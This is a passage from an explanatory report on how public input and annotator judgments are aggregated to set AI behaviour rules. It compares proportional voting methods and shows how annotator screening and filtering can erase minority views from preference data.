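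A second vote, on the final wording of the rules, would be an easier safeguard. Neither project asked its participants to approve that wording, although 75 principles are few enough for each person to vote on a large share of them. The vote would show which merged and reworded rules people still recognise as their own, but it would not recover the statements that moderators removed.

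## Representing minorities when votes are incomplete

Suppose 1,000 people vote on how an AI assistant should behave, and the organiser publishes the ten statements with the most support. If 510 people agree with one set of ten statements and 490 agree with a different set, all ten published statements come from the first set. The list would be the same if the other 490 people had not voted. If the software identified the two sides as groups, group-aware consensus would reject both sets. Another option is to divide the ten places in proportion to each side's size, as many countries do with parliamentary seats.

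In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues work out how to represent minorities when each person votes on only a few statements. They treat the statements as candidates in an election, an agree vote as an approval, and the final list of k statements as the elected committee.

### When a list is fair

If n people vote and the list has k places, n/k people are enough to claim one place. A list provides *justified representation* (JR) if, whenever at least n/k people approve of the same statement, at least one of them approves of something on the list. In the opening example, n/k is 100. The group of 490 people is larger than that, and none of them approves of any published statement, so the list does not provide JR.

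JR is weak because it requires only one satisfied member per group, and it entitles a group of 490 people to no more than a group of 100. Under *extended justified representation* (EJR), larger groups are entitled to more. If a group has at least ℓ × n/k members who all approve of the same ℓ statements, at least one member must approve of at least ℓ statements on the list. The 490 can then claim four places and the 510 can claim five, with one left over.

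A smaller example shows how JR and EJR differ. Nine people are choosing statements to fill three places, so a group of three can claim one place. Six of them approve of three statements about privacy, A, B and C. The other three approve of two statements about religious comfort, D and E. Choosing the three most popular statements, A, B and C, would leave the smaller group with nothing. JR rules that list out but permits A, D and E, which would give a third of the people two thirds of the places. EJR requires two statements on privacy and one on religious comfort.

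*Proportional approval voting* (PAV) finds such a list by giving each person diminishing returns. The first statement on the list that a person approves of is worth 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. If person i approves of aᵢ statements on the list, the score is

score = (1/n) × Σ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/aᵢ)

where the sum covers all n people, and a person who approves of nothing on the list adds zero.

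| List | Six privacy voters | Three religious voters | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 11 | 0 | 11 | 1.22 |
| A, B, D | 6 × (1 + 1/2) = 9 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 12 | 1.33 |
| A, D, E | 6 × 1 = 6 | 3 × (1 + 1/2) = 4.5 | 10.5 | 1.17 |

PAV chooses two privacy statements and one religious statement. The list with the highest score always provides EJR, but finding it can take too long because there are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose ten statements from 200. Software can instead start with any list and swap statements until no swap raises the score by enough. The resulting list still provides EJR.

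Popular statements can undo this protection. Suppose all nine people also approve of statement F, which says that an AI assistant should be honest. Before dividing by nine, the list F, A, B now scores 14 points and F, A, D scores 13.5, so PAV drops the religious statement. This happens because the religious voters already have a statement they approve of, and even EJR permits it. Public input on AI contains many statements like F, so a list can satisfy these definitions and still omit everything that distinguishes a minority. Halpern and colleagues removed statements with more than 60% approval from their Polis tests because they made the guarantees trivial. They suggest that organisers could do the same to learn about less obvious opinions.

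### Why a fixed questionnaire fails

Proportional approval voting (PAV) depends on which statements the same person approves of, and approval totals don't show this. Suppose a list has two places, half the population approves only of statement 1, and the other half approves of both 2 and 3. Each statement has 50% approval. A list of 2 and 3 would include nothing that the first half approves of, so a fair list must include 1. But identifying which of the three statements must be included requires asking at least some people about two or more of them.

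Suppose these three statements are hidden among m statements, and the organiser decides before the vote which pairs to ask about. If she asks about fewer than one in 18 of all pairs, the chance that she includes any of the three useful pairs is at most 3/18, or 1/6. If she misses them, she can only pick two of the three statements at random, which includes statement 1 two times out of three. Her chance of a fair list is therefore at most 1/6 + 2/3, or 5/6, even if she learns how the entire population would vote on each pair she asks about. With 1,000 statements, one in 18 pairs is 27,750.

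Longer lists can require many more questions. For a list with six places, Halpern and colleagues describe seven statements that cannot be told apart until someone votes on three of them together, so the number of questions grows with m³, where m is the number of statements. A computer search found cases where it grows at least as fast as m¹¹, which for 100 statements is 10²² multiplied by a constant. These are worst cases designed to make the organiser fail, and real opinions probably require fewer questions.

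Sparse data still make overlaps hard to measure. If the votes in the Taiwanese consultation on Uber were spread at random, about 33 of the 1,921 participants would have voted on both statements in any given pair, and only about four on all of any given three.

### Showing newcomers promising statements

Halpern and colleagues solve the problem with adaptive querying, which uses earlier votes to decide what to ask next. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary list of k statements. It shows each new participant the whole current list plus some statements from outside it, to find out whether any outside statement appeals to people who approve of few on the list. It then estimates how much each outside statement would add to the PAV score, adds the best one, and removes the statement whose removal lowers the score least. It stops when no addition would raise the score by 1/k or more, at which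 point the list satisfies EJR.

In the nine-person example without statement F, the algorithm might start with A, B and C. Adding D would give three people their first approved statement and raise the score by 3/9, or 0.33, which is exactly 1/k. D therefore replaces one of the privacy statements, say C. The best addition to A, B and D is then C, but it would be a third approved statement for six people and add only 0.22, which is less than 1/k, so the algorithm stops.

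The number of queries this takes depends on what each query reveals. In the idealised version, one query reveals how the whole population would vote on a small set of statements. In the realistic version, one query reveals the votes of one randomly chosen person, so the algorithm has to ask many people to get a reliable estimate. The table gives the growth rates and the number of queries the formulas give for choosing five of 100 statements when each person votes on 20. The figures for the realistic version assume 95% certainty.

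| | Full EJR | EJR only for groups twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population answers each query | m k² log k; about 400 queries | m k log k; about 57 queries |
| One person answers each query | m k⁶ log k log m; about 2.2 billion people | m k³ log k log m; about 6.5 million people |

This is far better than m¹¹ when there are many statements, but no consultation will have 2.2 billion participants. Halpern and colleagues therefore also designed a version that needs fewer votes. It reuses old votes, shows promising statements more often and swaps a statement as soon as the votes show with enough confidence that the swap helps. When they ran it on real data, they loosened its confidence requirements further and so lost the formal guarantee.

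Stronger assumptions about people's opinions also reduce the number of questions. In *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information*, Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2025) assume that statements lie along a single line, such as left to right, and that each person approves of everything within one stretch of it. Their algorithm can ask someone whether all the statements she approves of lie between two points, which rules out many statements at once. The expected number of questions per person then does not depend on the number of statements, and the list is guaranteed to be proportional under a definition similar to EJR. But, as with the single axis in Community Notes, the model cannot represent a person whose religious objections leave her approving of statements scattered along the line.

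### Tests on Polis and Reddit data

Halpern and colleagues tested their algorithms on 13 Polis datasets with between 87 and 1,000 voters and between 31 and 1,719 statements. Each simulated participant voted on 20 statements, and the algorithms chose lists of five, seven or ten statements. The simulations needed a vote available for every participant on every statement, so the researchers filled in the missing votes by matrix factorisation and treated the result as the truth.

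Each list's rating was 1/(k × the largest possible gain from adding a statement). A rating of 1 or more guarantees EJR, while a rating of 0.75 guarantees the same protection only to groups a third larger. In 38% of cases, choosing the most approved statements produced a list rated below 1, even with access to every vote. The economical adaptive algorithm saw only 20 votes per person, but its lists were rated 1 or more in 83% of cases and never below 0.75. The basic adaptive algorithm often failed because it needed more than the few hundred voters available.

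One test combined Reddit votes from r/politics and r/Conservative, two forums at opposite ends of American politics, with 608 voters and 2,135 comments. When the list consisted of the ten most approved comments, about 60% of voters approved of seven or more of them, while about 25% approved of at most one. With the PAV-based algorithm and full information, only about 40% approved of seven or more, but fewer than 10% approved of at most one. The algorithm that uses fewer votes came close to these results with 20 votes per person.

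The Polis results depend on votes that software filled in. If the software assigned the majority's opinion to members of a small minority, those people would appear satisfied with lists they disliked, and the test would not detect the error. A live consultation would avoid this problem because the algorithm would question real participants instead of predicting their votes.

### Covering as many people as possible

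PAV gives a large group several places, but an organiser might prefer to use them to reach people who have nothing on the list yet. In *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2026) measure a list's diversity by the share of people who approve of at least one statement on it, known as the Chamberlin–Courant score. A person's second approved statement adds nothing to the score. In the nine-person example, A, B and C cover 67% of people, while any list with at least one privacy statement and one religious statement covers everyone.

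Coverage can represent smaller groups than PAV can. The software builds the list greedily, each time adding the statement that the most uncovered people approve of. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the 50 believers' statement would get a place as soon as no other statement had the approval of more than 50 uncovered people. But coverage doesn't guarantee any group a place, whatever its size, and anyone who also approves of a popular statement on the list counts as covered.

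Finding the best possible list is again too slow in general, but the greedy method always achieves at least 63% of the best coverage. Lindeboom and colleagues proved that, to get close to that 63%, the number of votes needed grows with m² for a fixed questionnaire but only roughly with m for an adaptive one. In their example, with 1,000 statements and eight places, the adaptive method needs 432,920 votes. At the Polis median of 28 votes per person, that would take about 15,500 people. The method can also apply quotas, such as a minimum number of statements written by members of a demographic group, but the number of votes needed for the guarantee then rises to about 950 billion.

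Far fewer votes were enough in simulations on 18 Polis datasets and 100 artificial ones. With about 20 votes per person, the algorithms achieved 85–95% of the coverage possible with full information. Lindeboom and colleagues also made 10% of the answers wrong, to imitate tired or careless participants. These errors reduced coverage by only 3–5% when ballots were complete. When ballots were incomplete, coverage fell to 70–80% of the full-information level with about 20 votes per person, and recovered to 85–95% with about 100.

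On the Polis datasets with full information, the better of the paper's two algorithms covered 8.6% more people than PAV and 6.3% more than a list of the most approved statements. PAV therefore covered slightly fewer people, on average, than the most approved statements did. PAV aims for a proportional list, which does not always minimise the number of people left uncovered.

### Treating silence as disagreement

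"Full information" in these tests also includes invented votes, because Lindeboom and colleagues counted every missing or neutral vote as disapproval. Participants had seen 18.2% of the statements on average, and 16.4% of their responses were neutral. Lindeboom and colleagues doubted that the recorded votes were representative enough to extrapolate from, partly because up to a third of participants in some conversations had voted only once, often on their own statement. Most recorded votes were also approvals, so extrapolating from them would have made high coverage too easy to achieve.

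Treating missing votes as non-approval gives the lowest possible coverage for any given list of statements. The coverage of around 80% that eight statements achieved in the tests is therefore a cautious figure. Lindeboom and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between partial and full information may not be equally cautious.

Outside a simulation, counting missing votes as disapproval would also change which statements win. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people see a late statement and 90 approve, while 800 see an early one and 300 approve. The late statement would have 9% support and the early one 30%, even though 90% of the people who saw the late statement approved of it, compared with 37.5% for the early one. The rule penalises people who raise subjects late, because it counts everyone who never saw their statements as disapproving.

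The researchers also removed participants who had approved of nothing, because no list could satisfy them. That is reasonable when comparing algorithms, but an organiser who reported coverage this way would exclude the people most dissatisfied with the options. If 100 of 1,000 participants rejected everything they saw and a list covered 80% of the other 900, the list would cover only 72% of all participants.

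### Writing statements that nobody submitted

All of these methods choose from statements that participants or organisers wrote. If no statement expresses a minority's view, its members have nothing to approve of together, so the definitions of fairness don't entitle them to representation. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues) uses a language model to write new statements from people's descriptions of their opinions.

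They also use a different definition of fairness, *balanced justified representation* (BJR), which considers how well a statement expresses a person's view. It assigns each of the n people to one of the k statements on the list, with about n/k people per statement. A list fails if at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, while each of them rates their own assigned statement below it.

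Graded ratings address the problem with "an AI assistant should be honest". Suppose the three religious voters rate how well each statement represents their views, giving that one 3 out of 6 and the statement on religious comfort 6. Assigning them to the honesty statement would be acceptable with simple approvals but not with ratings, because all three prefer the same alternative and there are enough of them to claim a place for it.

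To build the list, the software looks for the statement and group of n/k people for which the lowest predicted rating in the group is as high as possible. It assigns the statement to that group, then repeats the search with everyone else. Fish and colleagues proved that this satisfies BJR if the language model always finds the best statement and predicts ratings perfectly.

A pilot study collected written opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote candidate statements and predicted how each person would rate them, and the process produced a list of five. A new sample of 100 people rated the five statements, and the researchers then matched 20 people to each. Of the 100, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated the match below "well".

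The predictions were fairly accurate, with an average error of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. But it could not reliably work out which people might agree on a statement, so the researchers used clustering to suggest groups. A minority that the clustering misses is therefore less likely to get a statement written for it, much as in Polis.

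Scale is another difficulty. Fish and colleagues proved that, with 100 people and five places, no process can guarantee even JR if the model reads only 16 people's opinions at a time, however many queries the process makes. In the worst case, every small batch contains a narrow view that hides a more widely shared one. If opinions follow some regular structure, as they probably do, random samples can be large enough, and the required sample size does not grow with the population.

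The guarantee of representation comes from the procedure around the language model, not from asking the model for a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which draws on 3,000 people's opinions and 4,500 people's judgments of summaries, warns that such summaries may underrepresent minorities. They can also change with the order in which the model receives the opinions.

### How the methods compare

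*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several ways of choosing a set of opinions, using Remesh discussions about protest with 105 to 307 Americans per question. It measures how many people approved of none of the chosen opinions. On four of the six questions, most opinions were so widely acceptable that when five were chosen at random, fewer than 5% of people approved of none of them. On the two controversial questions, that share was more than 20%.

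| Method | How it chooses | People left with nothing, on controversial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Most approvals overall | About as many as random choice, or more |
| Bridging | Highest approval in the least favourable political group | Fewer than engagement |
| JR, BJR and a version of BJR that avoids similar opinions | Places for groups of n/k people | Fewest when the list is very short |
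| Diversity | Widest range of opinions | Sometimes fewer than JR and BJR on longer lists |

Selecting by popularity does so badly because the most approved opinions tend to resemble one another, so they mostly please the same people. The representative methods did better without producing more divisive lists. The most broadly acceptable opinion on their lists usually had about as much support across political groups as the one on the list selected by engagement, though bridging did better on this measure by design.

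Remesh had inferred the missing votes, and Hafid and colleagues counted every probability above 50% as an approval. This rounding can exaggerate majorities, but the findings held on data from an online UK citizens' assembly where every vote was recorded. The measure of political fairness is a more serious limitation for minorities. It reports the median of five groups, from very liberal to very conservative, so one group could have nothing on the list without changing the median. The researchers chose the median so that a single outlying group would not dominate the measure, but an organiser may most need to know about that group.

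The comparison uses existing votes, so it cannot show whether participants would notice the difference. The randomised trial mentioned earlier provides some evidence that they do. Venkat (2024), in *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*, found that the social choice summary consistently did better than Polis's. The trial also included a third method, based on argumentation theory, which tries to keep comments within a perspective from contradicting each other. The social choice result supports the general approach, though Venkat says that adapting it fully to real conditions needs more theoretical work. The trial is also not direct evidence that minorities benefited, because an overall improvement could come mostly from people in the majority.

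### Who has no guarantee

The size of group that JR and EJR protect depends on the length of the list.

| Places on the list | Smallest protected group among 1,000 participants |
|---|---|
| 5 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 75 | 14 |

The 50 believers have no claim until the list has 20 places. With 75 places, as in Anthropic's public constitution, 14 people who agreed on a statement would have a claim. But adaptive querying cannot easily produce a list that long, because each person has to vote on the entire current list plus at least one other statement. That means at least 76 votes, far more than most Polis participants cast. Even a list of ten requires 11 votes, so the method could lose the same people that Polis's vote minimum excludes. An organiser could choose five statements on each of 15 subjects, but then a group would need at least 200 people to have a claim within each subject.

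Adaptive querying also gives early voters influence over what later participants see. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed questionnaire avoids this. Their proofs assume that every newcomer is a random draw from the whole population, but people often arrive in waves. In the Aufstehen conversation, Gelauff found that 26% of responses came in the first 24 hours. If early supporters share a view, statements that would appeal to later arrivals may look unpromising and be shown less often. The basic algorithm limits this risk by testing every outside statement again in each round. The more efficient version, which performed much better in the tests, concentrates on promising statements and is probably more vulnerable to early voters' influence.

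People who never took part do not count toward n. If believers make up 5% of the population but are half as likely as others to join, they would be about 2.6% of participants, and the list would need 39 places instead of 20 before they had a claim to a place. Choosing the list more carefully cannot correct this, because the vote matrix has no data on people who did not join.

JR, EJR and PAV count approvals but not objections, so they can select a statement that 5% of people want and 95% find offensive. This is useful in a report on public opinion, because readers should know that the view exists, but it is a reason to hesitate before using these methods to write rules for a model. When two rules in a model's constitution conflict, the developer has to decide which prevails, and a minority whose statement was selected could still lose at that stage. Grossi notes that work on representative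 lists has so far been almost entirely academic, so there is little practical experience with that decision.

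## Screening and filtering annotators

Proportional rules can represent only the people whose answers are counted, and paid annotators have to pass several checks before theirs are. The checks keep out bots and careless workers, but some can also wrongly flag an unusual opinion, like Dev's in the first example, as poor work.

| Filter | Typical test | What the developer removes | Risk to unusual views |
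|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring test | Does the applicant label samples as the researchers would? | The person, before any paid work | High if the samples involve values |
| Attention check | Did the annotator follow an instruction placed among the questions? | The person and all their answers | Low |
| Agreement between annotators | How often does this annotator match the others? | The person, or most of their influence | High |
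| Agreement on an item | Did everyone who judged this item answer alike? | All answers to that item | High on contested subjects |

### Hiring tests

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI screened annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Applicants flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and answers, and OpenAI compared their labels with its researchers' labels. They also ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI chose among them subjectively, using soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

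The question about cultural groups could broaden the team's backgrounds, but the contractors also had to pass tests of agreement with researchers at one company, which narrowed the range of their judgments. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that about 40 contractors did the work, 53% of them from Southeast Asia and 17% from the United States.

In the same year, Anthropic instead spot-checked workers' writing and did not filter anyone on agreement, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. When they later measured agreement, workers and researchers matched only about 63% of the time, where random clicking would give 50%. The average Anthropic worker would have missed OpenAI's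 cut-off, though the comparison is loose because the tasks differed.

Choosing people for their writing biases the pool towards the fluent and talkative. Chalkidis notes that Anthropic also left out comparisons in which the worker had expressed only the weakest available preference.

Whether an agreement test is reasonable depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. In the first, annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so it makes sense to test them against the designers' answers. In the second, annotators supply evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether an answer gives the right date, agreement between annotators is a sign of accuracy. If it concerns what the public thinks, disagreement is part of what the developer wants to measure, and a test that penalises it is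 inappropriate. Such a test is also inappropriate in the third role, where annotators have authority to decide as representatives of the public.

InstructGPT's test fits the first role, and its makers acknowledged that the model reflected the preferences of a specific group, not "human values" in general. Selecting annotators for agreeing with a developer's staff becomes a problem when the developer then presents their answers as what people want. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, so that a developer could check agreement on dates but not on religious comfort.

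### What developers disclose

Chalkidis examined the public documents for six model families, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, to see how each company hired annotators and filtered their answers.

| Model family | Early documents | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | Hiring tests, cut-offs and demographics | Nothing further from GPT-4 onward |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Writing checks and demographics | Outside platforms manage the workers; a list of their tasks |
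| Llama (Meta) | Tests of reading, writing and fit with the company's guidelines | Nothing on hiring |
| Gemini (Google) | Some attention to gender, age and ethnicity in certain projects | Nothing further |
| Gemma (Google), Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing on hiring | Nothing on hiring |

Even the early documents are incomplete. Meta tested whether applicants' answers fitted its guidelines on sensitive topics, but it described these tests for people who wrote example answers and may not have used them for those who compared answers. The documents contain even less information on filtering. Chalkidis suggests that companies now disclose less because they have less new to report about human feedback, concentrate on other capabilities and train more on text from models. Commercial secrecy may also be a reason.

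The documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 do not disclose whether or how the companies used human preference data. As noted earlier, Anthropic still has crowd workers select preferred answers, so annotator screening remains relevant. Without figures on rejected applicants and deleted answers, outsiders cannot measure the effects of the companies' filters. Most of the evidence comes from research datasets, whose makers describe their filters and often publish individual answers.

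### Attention checks

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 108 people in the United States to rate 150 prompts for an AI assistant from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They placed three instructions among the prompts to choose a number within a given range, such as 40 to 60, and excluded the eight people (7%) who missed any of them.

Such a check is good at catching random clicking. If all three ranges run from 40 to 60, someone who picks numbers at random passes one check about 21% of the time and all three about 1% of the time. But the strict rule also catches attentive people who make a mistake. The task took a median of 65 minutes, and if everyone overlooked one check in 40, about 7% of them would miss at least one of the three. The eight may have been careless or ordinary participants who had a brief lapse.

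Of the four filters, this one is the least likely to remove a viewpoint directly, because following the instruction requires no opinion. It could still do so indirectly if people who read slowly, tire easily or work on a phone also tend to have different views. There is little public evidence on this. Li and colleagues asked all 108 people about their backgrounds, so they could compare the eight with the rest without collecting new data, but eight people are too few to show much. A larger pool would be more informative. DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, would suit such a study because it has many raters of varied backgrounds for each conversation.

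An attention check also tests an annotator's opinion when the expected answer involves a judgment. Li and colleagues included three plainly harmful prompts, one of them about destroying skyscrapers with a car bomb, and three harmless ones. They used these as a reference and did not exclude anyone for their ratings. Excluding a person who rated the car bomb request harmless would seem safe, but the same rule applied to a borderline prompt would exclude people for disagreeing.

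### Assuming one right answer

Some developers instead estimate annotators' reliability from their labels. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that does this without any known correct answers. It starts with an estimate of each item's true label, usually the majority vote. It scores each annotator by how often their labels match these estimates, then estimates the true labels again with more weight on annotators who scored well. It repeats these two steps until the results settle.

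The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true label, so it can learn that someone often calls harmless answers harmful but rarely the reverse. In a simpler version with two labels, each annotator has a single accuracy p, and her vote has the weight

log(p/(1 − p))

An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, while one who answers by coin flip is right 50% of the time and has a weight of zero.

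Suppose ten annotators, eight from a majority group and two from a minority, judge whether 100 answers are acceptable. The two groups agree on 60 answers and disagree on the other 40, which concern religion. All ten annotators are equally careful, and each records her own view correctly 90% of the time.

The majority vote almost always gives the larger group's view, so members of that group match the estimated labels about 90% of the time. A minority annotator matches them on 54 of the 60 shared answers but on only 4 of the 40 about religion, or 58% overall. Her weight is 0.32, about a seventh of a majority annotator's, so the next round of estimated labels depends even less on her. A majority annotator who clicked at random on 80 of the 100 answers would get the same 58%.

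The minority is therefore outweighed, and a developer who removes everyone below 75% would exclude it, even if the groups differed on only 19 answers. If they differed on more than half, the minority's weights would be negative, and the software would count their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from none to all. Dawid and Skene's method, three later models and a simple majority vote all recovered the majority's views well, but became less accurate about the minority's views as the groups disagreed on more items.

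Even without screening, five labels per item are often too few to represent a minority. If 20% of annotators belong to the minority, about a third of items will have no minority annotator. Even if annotators make no mistakes, the minority will outnumber the majority on only about 6% of items.

### Removing disputed items

A developer can delete the items annotators disagree about instead of removing annotators. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this for a benchmark that tests reward models on text, images, video and sound. Three annotators chose between two outputs according to a written criterion. The team first discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid, then 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. Since 3,725 items remained, the second step must have removed roughly 650 to 900.

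Deleting disputed items removes both sides' answers, but it can still make minority views rarer in the final labels. Suppose 20% of annotators hold a minority view on an item, three annotators chosen at random judge it, and nobody makes a mistake. All three agree 52% of the time, so the filter deletes the item in the other 48% of cases. When the item survives, it has the minority's label only 1.5% of the time, compared with about 10% if the label were decided by a majority vote among the three without filtering.

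Jin and colleagues had a fair reason to delete items on which their annotators disagreed. The annotators were applying a stated criterion rather than reporting their own taste, so a disagreement more often indicates a mistake or a vague criterion. However, all three annotators were doctoral students in computer science, and other people may disagree about items on which they agreed. The benchmark also cannot measure how reward models handle the deleted items.

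### Testing people against themselves

A filter can also check whether an annotator contradicts herself, which doesn't require comparing her with anyone else. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in PluriHarms and PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings mentioned in the first section. They argue that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

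The simpler of their two measures finds pairs of similar prompts that the same person rated and counts a conflict if the scores differ by at least 15 points out of 100. Some conflicts were much larger. One PRISM annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

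The median PluriHarms annotator had conflicts on 37% of pairs, but this overstates the problem. The figure is based on seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was meant to be more harmful, so a 15-point gap in ratings may be correct. On the three pairs with equivalent meaning, 29% of the gaps exceeded 15 points and 17% exceeded 30.

The results about filtering depend on a second measure, which Ghafouri and colleagues calculated for PluriHarms. Three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

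inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her ratings of the same size

A ratio well below 1 means that she gives similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. A ratio near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to how much her ratings vary.

The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Across all annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. The abstract attributes a shift of over 13 points to filtering, but that figure is the gap between the two halves. The average for all annotators lies midway between them, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

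Ghafouri and colleagues also checked whether filtering changes verdicts. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they report 17 flips when the five came only from the consistent half and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half, both compared with drawing from all annotators. Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%, while 17 and 11 together make 18.7%, so the headline figure probably combines the two comparisons. If so, keeping only the consistent half would change about one verdict in nine.

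That is still a large effect for a step that developers may treat as routine cleaning. It would probably be smaller in ordinary training data, because Li and colleagues chose 84% of their prompts from the middle of the range, where verdicts are easiest to flip.

### Inconsistent or merely permissive

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be permissive. But the inconsistency ratio does not measure contradictions directly, and it can penalise permissive people who never contradict themselves. Suppose two annotators rate 150 prompts, and a harm theme contains ten borderline prompts and ten severe ones.

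| Annotator | 50 mild prompts | 50 borderline prompts | 50 severe prompts | Ratio within the theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Permissive | 10 | 10 | 90 | about 1.2 |

Both annotators follow a fixed rule, and their ratings vary equally overall. The strict annotator rates everything in the theme 90 and so looks perfectly consistent. The permissive annotator distinguishes between borderline and severe prompts, and so looks less consistent than random ratings would.

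The example works because the theme contains no mild prompts. The language models were instructed to assign a theme only if it was explicitly relevant, which may have left many mild prompts out of the real themes too. Part of the correlation of −0.65 could therefore come from the measure. Running the analysis on repeated ratings of the same prompt would show whether it does, but PluriHarms has none, since each person rated each prompt once.

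### Losing a view without losing a group

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether an annotator's background predicts inconsistency. They looked at race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, sexual orientation, social media use and several psychological traits. None had a clear effect among the 97 PluriHarms annotators in this analysis. The largest difference was that women's ratios were about 0.04 higher (a typical ratio is around 0.9), which could be chance. Results for PRISM were similar. Small effects remain possible with so few people, but large ones are unlikely.

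This means that inconsistency is not specific to particular demographic groups, and that demographic checks can miss what a filter removes. Suppose 50 women and 50 men rate prompts, and half of each group is permissive. A filter that removes every permissive annotator leaves 25 women and 25 men, so a table of the annotators' sex would show the same even split before and after.

The harm ratings are also only weakly related to annotators' backgrounds. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators gave somewhat lower ratings, while people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. But demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included interactions between traits. Most of the variation came from the prompts. Recruiting a balanced sample is still worthwhile, but it does little to protect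 a viewpoint that is spread across every group.

Losing the more permissive annotators in PluriHarms means more prompts are labeled as harmful, and a model trained on the data would presumably refuse more requests. A developer may want that, since wrongly permitting an answer can do more damage than wrongly refusing one. But that is a policy decision, and the developer should make it openly instead of leaving it to a quality filter.

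### What filtering gains

Careless answers do real damage, and removing them can improve a model. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, studied comparisons made by ordinary chatbot users, whom a developer cannot test in advance. They propose showing each user answers from two models, one stronger than the other. If most people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

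1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

With μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user (η = 1) chooses the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user who clicks at random (η = 0) chooses it 50% of the time. The software estimates η from each user's choices, using the same kind of alternating procedure as Dawid and Skene.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each and kept the 80% who seemed most attentive. In four main tests, a language model trained on the filtered data beat its untrained version 1 to 6 percentage points more often than one trained on all the data did. When both answers in a comparison came from the same model, the filter had no useful information and the gain disappeared.

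The simulation could not have shown whether filtering removes users with minority tastes. It used a single reward model to set every attentive user's preferences, so all attentive users had the same tastes. A real user who likes short answers might choose the weaker model half the time because its answers are shorter, and the software would give her the same score as someone who clicks at random. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when the stronger model's appeal varies, which would help if the groups captured such tastes.

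Ivey and colleagues used real people's ratings to train models to predict how different demographic groups would rate the politeness of a text, then compared the predictions with the groups' actual answers. They cleaned the training data with their own method, NUTMEG, which allows each group its own right answer. Models trained on this data predicted better than models trained on every raw label or on data from methods that assume one right answer for everyone. For ratings of offensiveness, the choice of method made no significant difference.

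Noise can especially distort estimates of a minority's views, because there are fewer answers to average it out. In the simulation, raising the share of random answers from zero to 25% reduced NUTMEG's accuracy about the minority's views by an average of 4.2%. Not filtering at all may therefore also obscure those views.

### Separating noise from dissent

The most direct correction is to ask some questions twice. In the example with ten annotators, this can distinguish a careful minority annotator from a majority member who clicked at random on 80% of the answers, which measuring agreement with others could not do.

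| Annotator | Matches the estimated labels | Gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority view | 90% | 82% |
| Careful, minority view | 58% | 82% |
| Majority view, random on 80% of answers | 58% | 51% |

The two careful annotators each slip 10% of the time, so they repeat their own earlier answer 82% of the time, either by slipping neither time (0.9 × 0.9) or by slipping both times (0.1 × 0.1). A developer who judges annotators against their own earlier answers would keep these two and remove the third.

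Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their answers. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 16, the estimate for a careful annotator in the table has a standard error of about ten percentage points, which is usually small enough to tell 82% from 51%.

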